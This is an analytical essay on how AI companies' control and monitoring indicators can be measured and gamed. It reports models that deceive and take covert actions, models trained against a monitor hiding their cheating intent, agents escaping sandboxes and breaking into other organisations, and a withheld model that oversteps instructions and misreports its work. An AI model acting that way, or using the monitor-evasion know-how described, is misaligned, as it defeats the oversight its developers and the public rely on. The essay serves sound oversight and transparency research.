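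Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies should publish their evidence so that researchers can work out what the safety standards should be. Researchers can't do that if they have to trust a few reviewers' judgement. An auditor normally checks a company's claims against an agreed standard, but AI companies don't yet make standardised safety claims, and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk about auditing.

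McCandlish's argument is stronger for the secrets of faster training than for most facts about control. A rival couldn't build a better model by learning what share of Anthropic's agent activity its monitors review, or how long staff take to answer an alert at night. Companies could publish such figures and withhold the details of unfixed flaws. When they withhold something, reviewers should at least be free to say so and whether their conclusions depend on it. METR had that freedom in its November study of Anthropic, but METR and Redwood did not have it in their review of OpenAI.

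### Who can see each indicator

The table classifies each indicator by who had examined reasonably direct evidence for it, or had a legal right to receive such evidence, by late 2026. Companies sometimes volunteer figures that outsiders could not otherwise see, as OpenAI did for some of its response times. The table omits the share of real attempts that monitors miss, because even the companies don't know it.

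| Indicator | Who can see it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that users or victims notice and report | Public | No total for agent use |
| Company policies, control plans and system cards | Public | They don't establish what happens in practice |
| Announced pauses and withdrawn models | Public | Companies can keep other pauses quiet |
| Companies' ratings of their own risk | Public | Companies withhold some of the evidence |
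| Laws, standards and academic research on control | Public | They may have little effect on companies |
| Estimates of takeover risk | Public | Nobody can check them against many outcomes |
| Frameworks for managing risk from internal use | Mandatory reports | The public can read them, but the law sets no minimum quality |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Mandatory reports | Only the state receives them |
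| Incidents serious enough to meet the legal threshold | Mandatory reports | The Hugging Face attack did not meet it |
| Monitoring coverage | Admitted reviewers | The one published outside estimate predates OpenAI's expanded system |
| Resistance of monitors to staged attacks | Admitted reviewers | Short exercises on part of a system |
| Agent transcripts | Admitted reviewers | The company decides which ones to share |
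| Evidence behind a control argument | Admitted reviewers | Access and publication rights vary |
| Dates, methods and pass marks of tests before internal use | Company only | Outsiders can't confirm that the tests came first |
| Typical response times, including at night | Company only | Published figures cover selected alerts or incidents |
| Total number of attempts caught | Company only | Changes in coverage affect the count |
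| Completeness and integrity of agent logs | Company only | No published outside test |
| Safety cases for individual workloads | Company only | No completed examples published |
| Reasons for adopting each safeguard | Company only | Public explanations may leave out other motives |

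## How the indicators can be gamed

Nearly every indicator can improve without making a catastrophe less likely. At worst, the result is control theater, meaning visible control activity that does little to reduce risk. For example, a company that monitored every agent but had nobody on duty to answer the alerts could report perfect coverage while stopping almost no harmful actions.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies this to AI evaluation, arguing that as companies and their models learn what evaluators look for, the models can do better on tests without becoming safer in real use. *The changing north star of AI control* warns that control researchers could similarly end up optimising the trade-off between safety and usefulness in their experiments because it is easy to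 measure. It argues that they should care more about how long a bad model can act before someone detects it.

A company can publish misleading figures through deliberate gaming or honest drift. In deliberate gaming, someone picks a test, a denominator or a form of words because it makes the company look good. In honest drift, figures become misleading without anyone intending it. For example, staff might make a monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, then keep quoting a detection rate they measured before the change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that developers who write their own safety cases are also prone to confirmation bias. A model may also behave better when a situation looks like a test, which can mislead its developer as much as anyone else.

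These problems need different remedies. A fine for false statements may deter gaming, but it won't prevent honest mistakes, and no rule for companies will stop a model from recognising a test.

### When a model suspects a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which frontier models did much better than chance at judging which of the two a transcript came from.

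OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports how often the models took covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, before and after this training. On tests that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

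The training reduced covert actions roughly thirtyfold, but it also made the models more aware that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed thoughts about testing from a model's reasoning, it took more covert actions, and when they added such thoughts, it took fewer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. On a separate set of conversations that resembled real use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two results are not directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why the second improvement was so much smaller.

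Later research is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one team found that thoughts about testing had little effect on how several openly available models behaved. Another found that such thoughts made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Researchers also trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work, and the models then scored as safer even though their reasoning never mentioned a test. Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about testing can therefore give only a lower bound on how often the model suspects it is being tested, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes.

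The measured rate of misbehaviour could fall because models suspect more of their tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of its tests, the developer measures a rate of 5.5%. If the next model has the same two rates but suspects 90% of its tests, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The developer could honestly report that misbehaviour had dropped by almost two-thirds when nothing had changed in real use.

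A model need not be scheming to do any of this, since it may have learned that tests reward caution. But a scheming model would have a much stronger reason to look for signs of a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Redwood Research suggests that developers could, in theory, measure how well a model notices tests, acts covertly and controls what its reasoning reveals. The better a model is at these things, the less a good result on an alignment test should reassure developers.

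### Training a model to satisfy its monitor

Developers can create a similar problem if they train a model against the monitor that is meant to catch it. If reinforcement learning lowers the reward when the monitor flags something, the model can get a higher reward either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. Both produce fewer flags, so training reinforces both and doesn't distinguish between them.

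In early 2025, OpenAI found that its models often wrote openly in their reasoning that they planned to cheat on a task, so another model could catch them by reading it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising these "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. The company recommended against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

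Here is what a developer might see, using invented figures for 1,000 attempts at a task and a monitor that catches only open cheating.

| | Cheats openly | Cheats without visible signs | Flags | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training against the monitor | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| After | 5 | 60 | 5 | 8% |

Flags fall by 94%, while cheating falls by only 35%. The training therefore reduces cheating, but it also makes the flags useless as a measure of cheating, because the monitor now misses almost all the cheating that remains. A developer who looked only at the flags would think the problem was nearly solved.

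Training can select for models that fool the monitor even without an explicit penalty. After OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked what the company did when it caught an agent hacking during training. He suggested that if OpenAI shut down that attempt and let the rest of the run continue, it would still be selecting for such models. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that many details still needed work and that the company was trying to be careful, in an exchange quoted by thezvi.

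Developers may also put training pressure on a model's reasoning without realising it. In what looks like an honest mistake, Anthropic told METR in 2025 that training had put negligible pressure on Claude Opus 4's reasoning, and later found that this might be wrong.

One precaution is to keep a second monitor that is not used in training. If the training monitor flags much less misbehaviour than before but the second monitor flags just as much, the model has probably learned to evade the training monitor. But the second monitor also becomes less reliable if staff keep changing the training until that monitor's results look good, because they are then using those results to select models.

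### How companies could flatter each indicator

Most of the cases covered earlier show an opportunity for gaming, without showing that anyone took it.

A company can pass a control evaluation by choosing a weak red team, giving it too little time or telling it nothing about the safeguards. It can also run the evaluation after a "limited trial" has begun. METR argued in 2025 for testing before internal use, but at minimum it asked only for tests before "widespread" use, so a company could comply while some staff already had the model. Before OpenAI returned its withdrawn model to staff, it replayed old sessions, which was a weak adversarial test. The company described this openly, so the example shows how an evaluation could be gamed but isn't evidence that OpenAI gamed one. To guard against weak red teams, evaluators can first have the team attack with the safeguards switched off. If the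 team can't cause harm even then, its failure against the full safeguards isn't evidence that they work.

A company can raise its coverage figure by leaving unreviewed sessions out of the denominator. Suppose monitors review 900 of 1,000 sessions, which is 90% coverage. If the company reclassifies 80 of the unreviewed sessions as experiments outside the monitoring programme, coverage rises to about 98% without anyone reviewing another session. OpenAI's March figure counted only coding agents, but the company disclosed this. The gap that METR and Redwood Research later found looks more like a fault OpenAI had missed than a deliberate choice of denominator.

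A company can make its response time look shorter by measuring it from the stop order instead of from the alert. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. That figure leaves out how long staff take to give the order. In the September escape, the model kept working for almost two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert.

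Keeping logs takes much less work than reviewing them. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues that companies should at least log their internal AI use and review the logs afterwards, but a company can do the logging and neglect the review. Anthropic held transcripts of several break-ins for months before it found the break-ins, which looks like neglect. Still, a company that doesn't look for incidents has fewer to report, which gives it a reason not to look.

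A safety case can include a long section on monitoring that doesn't affect its conclusion. Anthropic's risk ratings would probably have been the same without the claim that its safeguards would prevent harm. The company also gave its other reasons, so nothing suggests that it was trying to mislead readers. Advertising such a rating as proof that the monitoring works would be control theater.

The clearest evidence of more than an opportunity for gaming comes from disclosure. OpenAI knew that its agents had written thousands of posts on a German wiki, but told the public only after others had found them. That is selective disclosure, although it doesn't establish why the company kept quiet. OpenAI has since been more forthcoming with those affected. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more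 than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That total shows the scale of the problem much better than a few detailed incident reports do.

A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing vague promises and putting its firmer ones in a document that the law doesn't cover. Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of roughly this. OpenAI also has two documents. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers legal requirements, and its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. The law allows this arrangement, so it shows that companies could comply only on paper but doesn't prove bad faith.

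Risk estimates are the easiest indicator to manipulate, because a small change to one uncertain input can halve the estimate. In August, Anthropic raised the risk rating for its own models, even though it had an interest in a low rating and thought it could have defended the old one, which is evidence against gaming in this case. However, METR found that the public version of the report with the new rating understated how fast research was accelerating, so an honest overall rating doesn't guarantee that readers are fully informed.

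### What the remedies cost

Google DeepMind has named its measures in advance. If companies also fixed their thresholds in advance, they would find it harder to decide afterwards that a bad result was acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether its successor met the same threshold.

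Fixing a threshold in advance reduces flexibility, and a badly chosen one could block a safe model or let a dangerous one pass. A fixed measure also gives everyone more time to optimize for it, which makes Goodhart's law more of a problem. It would help to publish the measure and the pass mark in advance but use new attacks in each test. Someone must still enforce the result, and OpenAI's leaders, for example, can overrule their safety advisers.

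Planted test events are staged attacks or harmful transcripts that someone slips into normal activity to see whether the monitors and staff catch them. Because the company knows how many events it planted, it can calculate the share that were caught, which it usually can't do for real incidents. But it needs a lot of events to support a strong claim. If it plants 20 and its monitor catches them all, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86%, because a monitor with that rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time. If it plants 200 and the monitor catches them all, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 98.5%.

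Planted events also give staff more alerts to handle, when false alarms already make alerts hard to take seriously. Roon, an OpenAI employee, pointed out in an exchange covered by thezvi that monitoring software sometimes goes down, and asked whether people would accept systems that stop work whenever it does. An unannounced drill could test this by switching off a monitor and checking whether its agents stop, but each successful drill would interrupt someone's research.

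The larger weakness is that planted events show only how well monitors catch the kinds of attack the events' designers thought of. A team that both plants the events and tunes the monitor will sooner or later tune the monitor to the events. Outsiders should therefore choose at least some of the events and keep those secret until the test is over.

Outside testers who are allowed to publish can check a company's claims and report results it would rather keep quiet. They can also look for problems the company didn't consider. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case searched each step for "defeaters", meaning specific reasons it might be wrong, and then wrote counter-arguments. A company that only asked reviewers to confirm its evidence would have missed many of these objections.

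Such reviews take up employees' time and may expose trade secrets. Testers who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their findings, even if the company can't veto what they publish. The right to publish reduces this problem only if testers can also reveal important redactions, which METR and Redwood Research could not do at OpenAI. The Straits Times reports that they expect more transparency in future evaluations.

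A company could publicise the incidents it caught and leave out those it missed. This would be much harder if it reported how many agent sessions took place, how many it reviewed, how many incidents its live monitors caught and how many it found only later.

A company that searches harder for incidents will look worse if readers focus on the number found. Suppose one company reviews all its activity and finds 100 incidents, while another reviews a representative tenth of its activity and finds 12. The second has probably had about 120, but its lower count makes it look far safer. Publishing the share reviewed lets careful readers correct for this, though perhaps not journalists or investors. Publishing full counts may also expose a company to lawsuits, and those counts still omit incidents that nobody has found.

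### Pauses and a shelved release as costly evidence

A company can't easily fake an action that requires a large sacrifice, so these actions may be better evidence than anything it writes. OpenAI took three of them in the late summer and autumn of 2026.

| Action | What prompted it | What OpenAI gave up |
|---|---|---|
| August pause | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that the coming Astra model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and longer for its largest planned run |
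| September pause | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days of training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | A release it had planned for October |

They do suggest some commitment. OpenAI was in a close race with Anthropic, and delays in training can slow every later model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused after the two weeks, until staff could move them to more secure environments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", which a company would not say just to please investors.

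But a sacrifice shows commitment only if a less committed company would probably have acted differently. By August, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and its staff had missed several warnings. Joshua Saxe, quoted by thezvi, called OpenAI's pause the behaviour of "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest". No company wants models that hack their own containers, work together to undermine their own usefulness, and create legal liability. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had little choice. He still gave it credit, because a company that won't be cautious when caution is in its own interest is unlikely to be cautious when caution goes against that interest.

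Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company that puts safety first would pause after 90% of attacks like the one in July, and a company that cares mainly about its business would pause after 60%. An observer who initially thought the two descriptions equally likely should, after the pause, give the first a 60% chance (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). If the second company would have paused after only 10% of such attacks, the observer should give the first description a 90% chance. The two-week pause is therefore stronger evidence the more choice the company had.

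OpenAI's own rules also gave it a reason to pause. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework had required safeguards during the development of any model that reached the "Critical" level, and on 7 August 2026 the company judged that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. If the rule influenced the decision to pause, a threshold OpenAI had set 16 months earlier helped to slow a valuable project, which would be better evidence of commitment than a pause made only in response to bad publicity. The published accounts don't separate the effect of the rule from that of the attack.

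Outsiders also can't check how much the pauses set a company back. Altman said in August that he still expected to release great models soon and that the delay affected later ones. Mowshowitz wrote that there wasn't enough information to know how painful the delay would be. He also noted that companies sometimes have to redo training for other reasons, and that Anthropic had rewound part of Mythos's training after an alignment mistake. Pauses can therefore be gamed too, because a company could present an ordinary restart as a sacrifice for safety. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this.

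The September pause tells us more about the safeguards because OpenAI used it to run a real adversarial test of them. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The test also supports the less flattering reading, since the flaws had presumably been there while OpenAI was training its most capable models. The 11-day pause ended with better barriers, which is a sign of willingness, but it began because the old ones had failed.

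OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of willingness, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had the model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. It gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for holding the model back.

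OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve the model. Customers don't want an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work, so the decision may have been good product management. The delay was fairly short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later, days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

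For AI control, a bigger limitation is that the decision concerned public release. According to Rai, Jain said that OpenAI holds models to a particularly high standard for release to users. That leaves open whether employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, with much more access than a customer would have had. The model also failed because of how it behaved, so the result is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's monitors and barriers could have contained it.

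Jackson's main objection is that a private company shouldn't decide whether to release a potentially dangerous model. A company with that freedom could withhold one model and then release the next under more pressure. OpenAI's commitment would be easier to judge if it paused a project because of a threshold it had already published, at a time when a competitor was about to overtake it and no recent break-in could explain the decision.
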